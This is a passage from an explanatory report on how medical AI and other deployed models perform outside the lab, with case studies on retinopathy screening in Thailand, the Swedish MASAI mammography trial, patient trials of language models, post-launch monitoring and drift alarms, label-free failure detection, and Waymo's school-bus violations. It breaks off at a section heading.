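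The third row shows that the model could rank the kidneys again, but at the fixed threshold it cleared only about a quarter of the healthy ones. So the team retrained it on the old and new images together and ran a second silent trial on 711 more kidneys, in which it cleared about half.

Kwong and colleagues also calculated results for separate groups of patients. Sensitivity was 100% for girls, but that figure comes from only six obstructed kidneys, so the true value could be as low as 54%. Users needed less than a minute to get a prediction, which suggests the tool would fit into a clinic visit. A silent trial can't show whether surgeons would make better decisions with the tool.

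### Google's eye-screening system in Thailand

Diabetic retinopathy can cause blindness if nobody catches it early. Thailand has about 4.5 million people with diabetes and 200 retinal specialists, half of whom work in Bangkok. The health ministry wanted to screen at least 60% of patients a year but was reaching fewer than half. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the images to a specialist elsewhere. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) reports that the specialist typically replied within one to two weeks, but MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020) says it could take ten weeks. Google had a deep network that could in principle answer in under ten minutes.

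The network had already done very well on stored Thai images. *Deep Learning vs. Human Graders for Classifying Severity Levels of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Raumviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues, 2018) compared it with 13 graders from the national programme, including eye doctors, nurses and technicians. Among 3,083 images with at least moderate retinopathy, the network missed 92 and the graders missed 802. But the network raised 955 false alarms among 22,243 other images, compared with the graders' 400. The graders' sensitivity ranged from 41% to 95% across regions, and the network's from 89% to 99%.

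Both sets of scores may be somewhat too high. When the network and the grader agreed, the researchers mostly accepted their answer as correct, and specialists checked only a sample. A case that both missed could therefore count as a success for each.

The comparison also excluded 4,595 of the 29,943 images, or 15%, because the network, the grader or both rejected them as too poor to grade. The network alone had rejected 11% of all the images. This exclusion is reasonable in a study of accuracy, but a clinic has to decide what to do for each patient whose image the network rejects.

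Beede and colleagues visited 11 clinics over eight months, observing and interviewing nurses. Some rooms were poorly lit, and nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour. The system rejected more than a fifth of the images, according to *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*. That is about twice the rate in the stored collection. Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* gives a range of 8% to 39% for Thailand, so the rate at some clinics or on some days may be much worse than the average.

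Under the original rules, the clinic referred every patient with a rejected image to a specialist at another site on another day. This was hard for people who had no car or couldn't easily take time off work. Nurses retook or edited photographs to get them accepted, and were frustrated when the system rejected an image in which they could see no sign of disease.

The system also had to upload each image over the internet, which could slow screening. One nurse said that patients had been waiting since six in the morning and the clinic could screen only ten in the first two hours. The software did help where conditions were good. It let nurses act on a positive result at once, and one nurse who had screened 1,000 patients by herself found it a great help. Some doctors dismissed nurses' own readings ("They don't believe us," one nurse told Beede and colleagues), and nurses hoped the software's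 results would persuade them.

Google changed the referral rule in response. *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (Beede, 2020) explains that eye specialists began reviewing rejected images alongside the patient's medical records, and referred only those patients who needed it. This saved people a journey and didn't require a more accurate network.

Two years later, *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning in a multisite national screening* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) reported an accuracy of 94.7% for vision-threatening disease among 7,651 patients at nine primary care sites. This study mostly covers the same period as Beede's fieldwork in the clinics. It ran from December 2018 to March 2020, and Beede describes the fieldwork as running alongside a study of the system's performance. The reported accuracy therefore doesn't show that the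 system was repaired after the fieldwork. Apart from the referral rule, there is little evidence that the clinics' problems had gone away.

The network's accuracy is still impressive. It caught 91.4% of patients with vision-threatening disease, while the regional retina specialists who checked the same images caught 84.8%, and specificity was nearly identical. Unlike the earlier comparison, this one used patients who were in the clinic and got their results on the spot.

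The accuracy figure doesn't cover most of what the nurses had complained about. Clinics referred 2,412 patients, or 31.5%, but this total includes people with unreadable images or poor eyesight as well as those with signs of disease. The accuracy figure doesn't measure how many of them needed the trip, or how many went. The study also didn't show that the system could save specialists time, because specialists checked every image for safety.

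Yuan and Lee (2022), in *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy*, point out that the study implied but did not prove better attendance and more efficient use of staff. They add that the national programme's usual graders are not retina specialists, so specificity might be lower if they did the second check. There might also be nowhere to send the extra patients the system found.

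An invented example shows how much these other steps matter. Suppose clinics screen half of 1,000 people with vision-threatening retinopathy. The system rejects the images of 100 of them, but the clinics refer those patients anyway. It flags 91.4% of the other 400, or 366. If 70% of the 466 referred patients see a specialist, 326 of the 1,000 get care.

| Improvement | Extra people who get care |
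|---|---|
| The network misses nobody | 24 |
| 80% of referred patients attend, up from 70% | 47 |
| Clinics screen 60% of patients, up from 50% | 65 |

A perfect neural network would help fewer people than either screening more people or getting more patients to a specialist. The best argument for using the system in Thailand is therefore that it helps clinics do one of these, but neither study measured that. Retinal Physician's 2026 review still reports both that the system matched specialists and that poor lighting, weak connections and disrupted routines made screening harder.

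### Language models that did well alone but didn't help their users

The Thai system failed some patients by giving no answer. A system can also give its testers good answers but be of little help to its intended users. *Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs like ChatGPT* describes a trial by Bean and colleagues (2026), in which 1,298 members of the public worked through ten medical scenarios. Some used one of three large language models, and a control group did not.

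On their own, the models did well on the scenarios, but people who used them were no better than the control group at choosing an appropriate next step and were worse at identifying which conditions might be responsible. Bean and colleagues found that information often got lost in the conversation and that users had trouble using the models' suggestions.

A simple calculation helps to narrow down what must have happened. Let *m* be the share of users who get correct advice, given what they actually type, and *h* the share who would have reached the right answer without the model. If a share *a* of users follow the advice, whether or not it is correct, and the rest rely on their own judgement, then

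$$P(\text{right answer})=a\,m+(1-a)\,h$$

This is always between *m* and *h*. If users had received good advice, with *m* well above *h*, following it even some of the time would have put them ahead of the control group. Ignoring the models would have left them level. To do worse, users must have received advice that was worse than their own judgement, followed bad advice more readily than good, or put less effort into the problem because they had help. The standalone scores measure none of these, because testers gave the models the whole scenario.

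Medical training doesn't guarantee a better result. The same source describes a trial by Goh and colleagues (2024) with 50 physicians. The language model did well alone but did not significantly improve the physicians' diagnostic reasoning compared with conventional resources. A trial this small could have missed a modest benefit, so the larger trial is stronger evidence that models don't help their users.

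Both trials used made-up or prepared cases, and people may describe their own symptoms more fully than scripted ones. Language models change faster than researchers can run and publish trials, so the models in both studies are older than those now on sale. A newer model might ask better follow-up questions, which would address the first of the two problems Bean and colleagues found. A higher score on complete, well-written cases wouldn't show whether it asks better questions, but a company can find out by repeating the trial with its current model and real users.

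### The Swedish mammography trial

In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each screening mammogram. The MASAI trial tested whether a commercial AI system could safely reduce that work. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to screening with AI support.

The system gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read mammograms scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. If about a tenth of mammograms score 10, the average mammogram needs 1.1 readings instead of 2, or 45% fewer. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports a measured reduction of 44%.

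To find out whether the change was safe, the researchers had to wait for interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening and before the next one is due. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reported the final results in January 2026, almost five years after the first woman joined.

| | With AI support | Standard double reading |
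|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

This was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is at most slightly worse than the old one. The researchers had decided in advance to accept up to 20% more interval cancers. The observed rate with AI was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The method passed narrowly, because the upper end of that interval was just below the 20% limit.

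The data don't establish AusDoc's headline claim that AI cuts interval cancers by 12%. The difference between 82 and 93 interval cancers could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.41). To reliably detect a true 12% reduction, a trial would need about 1,000 interval cancers in each group, and therefore more than a million women.

The evidence that AI support found more cancers at screening is stronger. The sensitivities and interval cancers in the table imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI support and 262 without it, which matches the 29% increase that Lund University reports. Two randomly chosen groups should have about the same number of cancers, but adding the interval cancers gives totals of 420 and 355. If all 76 extra cancers found at screening would otherwise have come to light within two years, there would have been about 76 fewer interval cancers with AI support, rather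 than 11 fewer. Most of the extra cancers were therefore probably slower to cause symptoms. Finding them early may save lives, but some might never have caused harm, and two years of follow-up is too short to tell which.

The result is good enough for a health service short of radiologists to act on, because the service can do the same job with 44% less reading and no increase in false alarms. Lund University says that many Swedish regions have started to use AI support.

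The system also changed little for patients and staff. Women had the same appointment as before, and staff only had to connect the software to their existing computers. A radiologist still read every mammogram, so a patient whose cancer got a low score had one reader instead of two. The Thai system, by contrast, changed what nurses did with each photograph and what they told each patient, and a poor photograph could make that patient miss a day's work. MASAI is weaker evidence for countries where only one radiologist reads each mammogram, because there is no second reading to save.

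### Telling a workflow failure from a model error

A model error is a wrong answer to a usable input. A workflow failure occurs when the model gets an unusable input, answers too late, or gives an answer that nobody uses. The two need different remedies. For example, if inputs are unusable because the clinic is too bright, a hospital that retrains its model will waste a lot of money.

Model errors appear when researchers compare the outputs with a reference standard, as in the two-by-two table. Workflow failures mostly appear as gaps and delays, such as images without a result, repeated attempts at the same photograph, long waits between upload and answer, and referred patients with no record of an appointment. Analysts often delete incomplete records before calculating accuracy, which removes the evidence of workflow failures. Suppose that 1,000 patients come to a clinic, 200 get no result,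 and the model is correct for 95% of the other 800. Its accuracy is 95%, but only 760 of the 1,000 patients, or 76%, received a correct answer. A trial report should give both figures.

The pattern of wrong answers can also help distinguish a model's own errors from faults in how it receives data. A model's own errors usually vary from case to case and are more common in difficult cases. In Toronto, the model gave the same answer for every kidney, easy or hard, which pointed to a fault in how the images reached it. Errors that begin on a particular date or come from one machine may have a similar cause.

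Engineers can often find the source of a failure by rerunning the same cases under good conditions. When Kwong and colleagues saved the images in the original format, the AUROC recovered. Similarly, when a conversation with a language model goes wrong, engineers can test the model on the full scenario. If it now gets the case right, the fault lies in how the information reached it. If the saved conversation already contains the right answer, the fault occurred when the user read it.

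The rejected eye photographs are harder to classify, because changing the quality threshold would have moved the problem from one category to the other. In the earlier study of stored images, specialists reviewed 603 photographs that the network had rejected and a human grader had accepted, and they agreed with the network on 547. Lowering the threshold would therefore have spared nurses some rejections, but mainly by making the network grade images that specialists considered unreadable. Darkening the room, or taking a second photograph before the patient leaves, would be a safer first step.

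## Watching the model after launch and withdrawing it when it fails

A trial measures how a model performs only during the months the trial runs. Afterwards, a clinic may buy a new camera, doctors may start referring different patients, and engineers may move the software to faster computers. Someone has to notice if such a change makes the model worse, and someone needs the authority to switch it off.

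### Drift, late answers and silent failure

Drift, the shift that builds up while a model is in use, is not always harmful. If a clinic's patients gradually get older but the model works equally well at every age, its accuracy will stay the same.

Harmful drift is hard to spot because the model keeps producing answers. Ordinary software often crashes or shows an error message when it fails, but a skin-lesion model given a photograph of a carpet will still output a probability. Engineers call a wrong output with no error message a silent failure. Abdelkader, Abdelrazek and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Robustness in ML-enabled Software Systems*, asked 30 people who work with machine learning to choose their five biggest problems with deployed models. Silent failure came first with 19 votes, while inputs unlike the training data and a lack of transparency received 17 each.

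That ranking is only a rough guide. The researchers recruited people through their own contacts and online forums, and 33 of the 85 who agreed to take part finished the survey. Three of the 30 respondents had never deployed a model. A gap of two votes in a group this small could easily be due to chance.

The most direct way to find silent failures is to compare the model's outputs with the correct answers, called labels, but labels often arrive late or not at all. The prostate cancer model described earlier predicts survival over ten years, so a hospital would wait a decade for a full set of labels. A skin clinic rarely biopsies lesions that look harmless, so its doctors may learn about a missed melanoma only when the patient returns after it has grown.

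### Checking inputs, outputs and a sample of answers

Input checks need no labels and can run on every case. The simplest confirm that the file has the right format, no measurements are missing and the units are correct. In the Toronto kidney trial, a format check would have caught the switch from JPEG to PNG files on the first day. Yet only 13 of the 30 people in Abdelkader and colleagues' survey agreed that input checks were essential, and the other 17 strongly disagreed. After seeing a worked example, 21 rated them effective.

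Engineers can also compare the recent inputs as a group with the training data. Naveed, Grundy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, list the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test among the tools in common use. For one feature, such as the brightness of a photograph, it measures

$$D=\max_x\big|F_{\text{old}}(x)-F_{\text{new}}(x)\big|$$

where *F*(*x*) is the share of photographs with a brightness of *x* or less. With 200 old and 200 new photographs, the test raises an alarm at the 5% level when *D* exceeds about 0.136. With 20,000 of each, the limit is about 0.014, so a busy clinic would get alarms for changes far too small to affect a diagnosis. Checking many features at once also adds false alarms, as with a long list of stress tests.

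Output checks track what the model produces, such as the share of cases it flags. The skin model in the running example flagged 17% of photographs at the specialist clinic. If it started flagging every photograph, as the Toronto model did with kidneys, staff would know at once that something was wrong. But the flag rate falls to 10.7% when the model moves to a general practice where melanoma is rarer, even if its sensitivity and specificity are unchanged. The rate can also stay at 17% while the model gets worse, if it misses more melanomas and flags more harmless moles in their place.

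Neither kind of check can detect a change in the correct answer itself, such as when the pathologists in the earlier example broadened their definition of melanoma, because detecting that requires labels.

A clinic that can't label every case can label a random sample each week. The sample needs to include cases the model didn't flag, because a clinic that reviews only alerts will never see a missed case. If the disease is rare, affecting say 2% of patients, a random sample of 200 will include only about four who have it, far too few to estimate sensitivity. The clinic would need to label extra patients who are likely to have the disease, then correct its estimate of overall accuracy for oversampling them.

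### How long an alarm takes to sound

Suppose that a model was 90% accurate when the clinic adopted it, and that staff label 200 random cases a week. Chance alone will move the weekly score up and down, so the clinic sets its alarm three standard errors below 90%:

$$0.90-3\sqrt{\frac{0.90\times0.10}{200}}\approx 0.836$$

The alarm therefore sounds when the model gets 167 or fewer of the 200 cases right.

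If the true accuracy falls to 85%, the model will average 170 correct answers a week, still above the limit. The chance of 167 or fewer is about 30% in any one week, so the alarm takes between three and four weeks to sound on average. There is about a 5% chance that it will take more than eight weeks. The clinic could set the alarm closer to 90%, but would then get more false alarms.

| | Alarm at three standard errors | Alarm at two standard errors |
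|---|---|---|
| Correct answers that trigger it | 167 or fewer | 171 or fewer |
| False alarms while accuracy stays at 90% | One every 6.6 years | One every 37 weeks |
| Average wait after a fall to 85% | 3.3 weeks | 1.6 weeks |
| Average wait after a fall to 88% | 27 weeks | 6 weeks |

The right alarm depends on how serious a mistake is and how much work it takes to investigate a false alarm. If the clinic handles 1,000 cases a week, a drop of five percentage points in accuracy adds 50 mistakes a week, or about 165 before the stricter alarm sounds. If labels take four weeks to arrive, the delay adds another 200.

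Analysts can also pool the latest four weeks into one sample of 800. With the alarm again set at three standard errors, a fall to 85% has a 92% chance of triggering it four weeks after the drop. The weekly alarm has a 77% chance of going off by then. But a pooled score reacts slowly to a sudden collapse, so it makes sense to run both alarms.

An overall score can also hide a severe failure in a small group. If accuracy drops from 90% to 40% for a tenth of patients, overall accuracy drops only to 85%, and the weekly alarm takes as long to trigger as it would if accuracy had dropped to 85% for everyone. Clinics with enough cases can set separate alarms for each camera, site and patient group, though each alarm will have wider limits because it relies on fewer labels.

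### The fallback and the person with the switch

Staff need a fallback while engineers investigate an alarm. This is usually the method they used before the model, such as a second radiologist or an older risk score, and it works only if it is still available. A hospital that let its second readers go after adopting AI-supported mammography would need time to hire them back.

Engineers often retrain the model instead. When Abdelkader and colleagues asked what to do when a model starts to deviate from normal behaviour, 21 of the 30 respondents chose retraining and 10 chose replacing the model. Retraining can help when the patients have changed, but it won't repair a faulty data connection, and the retrained model has to go through the earlier checks again. One respondent suggested undoing the latest change where possible. That is quick and safe if a software update caused the problem, but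 the old version will do no better if a new camera caused it.

A hospital also needs to decide in advance who can switch the model off, and at what alarm level they must do so. This should be a named person, with a deputy for nights and holidays, because a committee that meets monthly could add as much as a month to the delays above. That person needs permission to act on incomplete evidence, because leaving a faulty model running may harm patients, which is worse than the extra work of switching off a sound one.

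### Detecting failure without labels

*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method, D3M, for detecting failures sooner, without waiting for labels. D3M uses underspecification, which means that different models can fit the training data equally well. If such models disagree more about new patients than they did about old ones, the training data probably did not determine how to classify the new patients, and the model in use may be wrong about them.

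Training many full networks would take a lot of computation, so D3M varies only the last layer. For each case, this layer outputs a distribution of possible scores for each diagnosis instead of a single score. The average scores determine the model's answer, and random draws from the distributions give alternative answers.

Before launch, engineers take a batch of *m* held-out cases and generate *K* alternative sets of answers. For each set, they count how often the alternative differs from the official answer, and they keep the largest share:

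$$\phi=\max_{k\le K}\;\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathbf{1}\big\{\hat y_i^{(k)}\neq\bar y_i\big\}$$

Here *ȳ* is the official answer and *ŷ* an alternative. They repeat this on many batches to learn what values of φ are normal. After launch, they calculate φ for each new batch of *m* unlabeled cases and raise an alarm if it is in the top 10%, or another chosen share, of the earlier values.

Suppose each batch contains 50 skin photographs, and in 90% of the batches before launch the largest disagreement was below 7 photographs. A later batch with a disagreement of 12 would trigger the alarm. Even if nothing has changed, about one batch in ten will also trigger it, or about five false alarms a year with weekly batches.

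The supporting theory assumes that the correct answer for a given input never changes, so D3M can't be expected to detect a new definition of melanoma. The theory also covers an idealised version of the method, for problems with two possible answers. Nguyen and colleagues note that even this version fails if the alternatives disagree as much on the old data as on the new. The chance of detecting a real problem is then not much higher than the false alarm rate, however many cases engineers collect. A more accurate starting model makes this failure less likely.

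The theory gives weaker support for the claim that an alarm means accuracy has dropped. The proof requires the probability that two models disagree to rise by at least twice the distance between the old and new distributions. But that distance is defined as the largest change in the probability of any event, including disagreement between the two models, so the probability of disagreement can't rise by more than the distance itself. The condition therefore can't be met whenever the distributions differ, and the case for trusting the alarms has to come from the experiments.

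In three of those experiments, researchers already knew that the new data made the model worse. The table shows how often D3M raised an alarm, with the standard deviation over ten runs with different random seeds. Detectron is an earlier method based on the same idea, but it needs the original training data and extra training after launch.

| New data | D3M, 10 cases | D3M, 20 cases | D3M, 50 cases | Detectron, 50 cases |
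|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease records from other hospitals | 38% ± 19 | 25% ± 28 | 69% ± 33 | 82% |
| Rebuilt CIFAR-10 photographs | 40% ± 10 | 45% ± 10 | 74% ± 12 | 83% |
| Camelyon17 tissue slides from another hospital | 89% ± 20 | 93% ± 5 | 99% ± 2 | 96% |

D3M did very well on the tissue slides, but on the heart disease records its results depended heavily on the random seed. A hospital would use only one copy of the monitor, and that copy might catch nearly every problem or miss most of them. A simpler method, which trains a classifier to tell old records from new ones, caught 98% of the heart disease shifts with 50 cases, but such a method can react to harmless changes.

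Nguyen and colleagues tested this weakness with a model that predicts whether hospital patients will die within 14 days. They trained it on records from before 2018 and ran it on each half-year after that. Its performance hardly changed, and D3M raised few alarms compared with the other methods. They then trained a model only on patients aged 18 to 52 and ran it on growing numbers of patients outside that range. Its performance dropped sharply, and all the methods detected it. The second test is fairly easy, because few hospitals would overlook such a large change in their patients' ages.

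Staff could therefore use D3M as an early signal to label more cases, but not as a replacement for labels. The alternatives share every layer except the last, so they are likely to share any shortcut too. The developer also has to build the special last layer into the model, so a buyer can't add the method to a finished product.

### What engineers say about monitoring

Naveed and colleagues cite the failure of Zillow's house-pricing model as one reason to monitor models. They surveyed 91 practitioners in 11 countries, of whom 77% monitor their systems and 70% have had problems with a model in live use. The most common problems were wrong or worsening outputs (38%), slow responses (25%) and overloaded or faulty infrastructure (14%).

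About three-quarters of survey respondents who monitored their models had found problems, compared with roughly half of those who didn't. Monitoring may reveal problems that teams would otherwise miss, or teams may start monitoring after something has gone wrong. The survey results are consistent with both explanations.

Finding and fixing a problem took less than a day for 16% of respondents and one or two days for 44%. The other 40% needed three days or more, including 12% who needed over a week. These figures are estimates from memory, and they leave out failures that nobody has noticed, however long those have been running.

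Only about a third of the respondents described what makes monitoring difficult. They mostly cited the extra work it creates, including false alarms, and the effort of setting it up. Engineers found it hard to choose alarm thresholds and complained of alert fatigue, in which people stop paying attention after too many false alarms. Missing or poor data, including missing labels, made up only 8% of the difficulties. This share may be low because only 12% of the respondents mentioned experience in healthcare, where monitoring depends heavily on labels. Engineers who work on online shopping often find out within minutes whether a recommendation led to a sale.

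The 77% may also overstate how common monitoring is. Naveed and colleagues cite an earlier survey of 188 practitioners that found most deployed models had no monitoring. Both findings can be true, because an engineer who monitors one important model and ignores four others still counts as monitoring. More than half of the 91 respondents had three years of experience or less, and 35% lived in Pakistan, so the sample may not represent the people who run hospital software.

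In Abdelkader and colleagues' smaller survey, user feedback was the most common way to discover that a model had gone wrong, with 19 mentions against 16 for monitoring tools. But users can report only the errors they recognise, so a nurse may complain about a false sepsis alert but has no reason to report one that the model failed to raise.

### The same model on a different computer system

A medical model's behaviour can change even when its weights and patient population stay the same. Developers often test a model on a single graphics processor, then split the work across several to serve more users. *Reliability Testing of Medical Model Performance under Distributed Deployment* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined how this affects medical models.

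Computers round numbers as they calculate, so the order of the steps can change the result. In standard computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes out slightly larger than 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3). Splitting a network across processors changes the order of millions of such sums. The effect is usually tiny, but it can reverse the ranking of two diagnoses with almost the same score. In one of the paper's examples, a model identified the same image as an abdominal CT scan on one system and a chest X-ray on the other.

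Researchers ran a medical language model, HuatuoGPT2-7B, on ordinary medical questions, first in the standard way and then split across two processors. The two runs gave different outputs on 12,409 of 48,622 questions from one collection (26%) and 7,517 of 16,407 from another (46%).

These rates are high enough to worry a hospital, but the change of system may not explain all of the differences. Wang and colleagues don't report running the model twice on the same system. If its output was partly random, many outputs would have differed anyway. They also don't say how many of the differences affected the medical content, or which version was right more often.

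In separate tests, the researchers slightly altered the pixels of medical images until the model gave the right answer on one processor and a wrong one on several. This succeeded for between 21% and 98% of images, depending on the model and the software. These are worst cases, and ordinary patients' images would cause far fewer disagreements. A few layers amplified the rounding differences. Running only those layers at higher precision lowered the average success rate of the alterations from 56% to 21%, although for one combination of model and software it fell only from 93% to 86%.

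A hospital can check for this problem with little effort by keeping a few hundred past cases with known answers. It can run them twice on the current system to see how much the outputs vary when nothing has changed, then run them again after every software or hardware change. Because the cases stay the same, changes in the patient population can't affect the result. The silent trial and the external validation also need to use the system the model will run on after launch.

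### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several US cities. Its cars repeatedly drove past stopped school buses in 2025 and 2026, and public records show several causes.

US law requires drivers to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car slowed to 5 miles per hour for a bus, then drove on while the bus's stop sign was still out. Waymo told the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) that it found this event through its own field monitoring (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*). The fault affected software released from 20 August until an update on 5 November. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October because of media reports (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025).

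Waymo had designed its cars not to block priority vehicles, a group that includes school buses. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* quotes the company's explanation that a car could stop for a bus, conclude that it was in the bus's way and drive on. The failure came from an engineering decision about how two rules interact, so training the cars to recognise buses better would not have fixed it. A stress test with a stationary bus and a long wait might have exposed the problem before release.

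Waymo finished installing the new software in November and formally recalled 3,067 vehicles in December. By then, the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 violations and asked the company to stop operating while children were travelling to and from school. NHTSA asked Waymo whether it would comply. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company declined, saying that its software fixes were sufficient. That business decision depended on how well Waymo could know that the fix worked. If violations had been occurring about once a week and the fix had changed nothing, there would still be a 37% chance of one week without a violation and a 5% chance of three.

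The violations continued, and *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that Austin had documented 23 by late January 2026. In one of them, on 12 January, the fallback to a remote worker failed. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) reports the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary findings that the car stopped and sent a query to a worker in Michigan about whether the bus's signals were active. The worker wrongly answered no, and the car drove past. Five other vehicles also illegally passed the bus.

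NHTSA later opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked, covering 2,895 vehicles. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the violations came after the company said it had fixed every car. The fix was therefore incomplete, but telling whether the rate of violations fell would require knowing how long each period lasted and how much the cars drove. Waymo says it has greatly improved the cars' behaviour and has received no citations since March 2026. Some violations could have gone uncited, because a citation requires someone to record and report the violation.

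An alarm triggered by a drop in overall accuracy would probably have missed these violations. Blad reports that Waymo told a local news station its cars safely handle thousands of school bus encounters a week, so 23 violations over several months would barely lower the success rate. When a single failure could kill a child, an operator needs an alarm that responds to individual events. In Austin, cameras on the buses provided evidence of the violations, but the school district had no power to switch the cars off.

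Waymo has restricted its service in other circumstances. In 2026, it recalled software that could let a car slow down and then drive into standing water on faster roads. The permanent fix wasn't ready, so the company tightened its weather limits and updated its maps. Every affected car had these changes by 20 April, according to NHTSA. The Austin schools had asked for a similar restriction, limited to a few hours on school days.

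## Why practitioners hesitate, adopt or over-rely

Waymo and the Austin schools knew about the same violations but disagreed about whether the cars should keep running. Practitioners also respond to a model's mistakes in different ways. Some abandon a model that makes fewer errors than they do, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. Others show automation bias, accepting a machine's output when their own judgement or other evidence would have been right. *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (Haritz, Krone and Liebig, 2026) describes the goal as calibrated trust, or confidence that matches what a system can and can't do.

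*Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?* (Yu and Talwalkar, 2025) distinguishes an organisation's choice to buy a tool from a worker's choice to consult it regularly. It defines "reliance" as how often the worker then replaces their own judgement with the tool's output. A hospital can pay for sepsis alerts that its nurses silence without reading, so the number of hospitals with the software doesn't show how many decisions it affects.

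### What people do after seeing a model make mistakes

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, ran five experiments with 2,367 participants in total. In three of them, participants acted as a business school's admissions officer. They read real applications from past students and predicted each student's percentile in the class. The researchers had also built a statistical model that used the same information. In the other two experiments, participants predicted how US states ranked.

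In the first experiment, the researchers randomly divided 361 people into four groups. One group skipped the practice round. The others reviewed 15 applicants and saw each one's true percentile, along with the model's prediction, their own, or both. Everyone then chose whether their own predictions or the model's would determine their pay for all of the next ten applicants, at $1 for each prediction within five percentiles of the truth.

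The model did better than people in all five experiments, but participants who had seen it perform were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it beat a human. A later paper, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016), adds that most people with no information about the model's performance had chosen it. Seeing the model's mistakes, rather than a general dislike of models, therefore put people off.

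Rejecting the model was sometimes reasonable. Suppose the model gets within five percentiles 30% of the time and a person does so 20% of the time. After 15 applicants, the model would be ahead about two-thirds of the time and behind about a fifth of the time. Someone who had seen it do worse than a person had weak evidence against it. But bad luck can't explain why some people rejected the model after seeing it do better. Dietvorst and colleagues also found that people lost confidence in the model faster than in a human who made the same mistake. They compare this to drivers who forgive themselves for choosing a slow route but stop trusting a satnav that chose it.

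It is less clear how strongly the result applies to practitioners. The laboratory participants were in their early twenties on average and could win at most $10, and the model was a statistical formula rather than a deep network. Experience might make the effect stronger. Dietvorst and colleagues cite a 1986 study by Arkes, Dawes and Christensen in which people with expertise in the subject relied less on an algorithm's forecasts and did worse as a result. Practitioners also see many more mistakes than the participants did. When 13% of a sepsis model's alerts are true, nurses deal with nearly seven false alarms for each real one. The early warnings may be worth the false alarms, but repeated errors still give nurses reason to doubt the model.

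Some experiments have found the opposite preference. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, report six in which members of the public followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from a person. The researchers measured this with the weight of advice:

$$\text{weight of advice}=\frac{\text{final estimate}-\text{first estimate}}{\text{advice}-\text{first estimate}}$$

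Someone who first estimates 40, is advised 60 and settles on 50 has given the advice a weight of 0.5. The same person might have stuck with 40 if forced to choose between 40 and 60, the kind of choice Dietvorst's participants faced.

The two sets of results are compatible, because Dietvorst's participants also tended to favour the model until they saw it perform. Logg and colleagues found that people gave too little weight to advice in general, even though they preferred the algorithm's. A doctor could therefore trust a model more than a colleague and still rely too heavily on their own opinion.

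### Letting people adjust the output

In the first experiment of their later paper, Dietvorst and colleagues asked 288 people to predict the percentiles of 20 high school students on a maths test. They told everyone that the model's predictions were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Participants earned $5 if their average error was within 5 percentiles, and $1 less for each additional 5 percentiles of error, so someone who used the model's predictions unchanged would have earned about $2. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four sets of rules.

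| Group | What participants could do |
|---|---|
| No changes | Use the model for all 20 students or not at all |
| Small changes | Use the model and adjust each prediction by up to 10 percentiles, or not use it |
| Some replacements | Use the model and replace up to 10 of its 20 predictions, or not use it |
| Free use | See every prediction and give it as much weight as they liked |

People were considerably more likely to choose the model when they could change its predictions, and they performed better as a result. In a second experiment, the size of the permitted change made little difference. In a third, people who could change the predictions were more satisfied, more likely to believe the model was better than they were, and more likely to choose a model again.

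Giving people control has a cost, because their adjustments often make an algorithm's forecasts worse. A cap limits the damage. If *ŷ* is the model's prediction, *y* the true value and δ the adjustment, then

$$|\hat y+\delta-y|\le|\hat y-y|+|\delta|$$

With δ capped at 10, the average error can't rise from 17.5 to more than 27.5, even if someone adjusts every prediction in the wrong direction. The increase would usually be much smaller. Suppose people's own predictions are off by 25 percentiles, and half of them use the model when they can't change it. The average error across everyone is 21.25. If adjustments raise the model's error to 18.5 but three-quarters of people now use it, the average falls to about 20.1 because more people benefit from the model.

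This preference for control may have little to do with algorithms. In a further experiment, Dietvorst and colleagues replaced the model with another participant who had no special expertise, and people still preferred predictions they could modify. They may want some say over any advice they expect to be imperfect. A manager could use the finding whether or not it is specific to algorithms, but the experiment weakens the claim that people hold machines to a special standard.

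Small adjustments suit a percentile better than a diagnosis. A radiologist who sees a tumour that the model missed needs to overrule the model completely. The rule that allowed some replacements is closer to that situation, but a hospital could hardly limit how many replacements its radiologists make in a day.

### Following a model that is wrong

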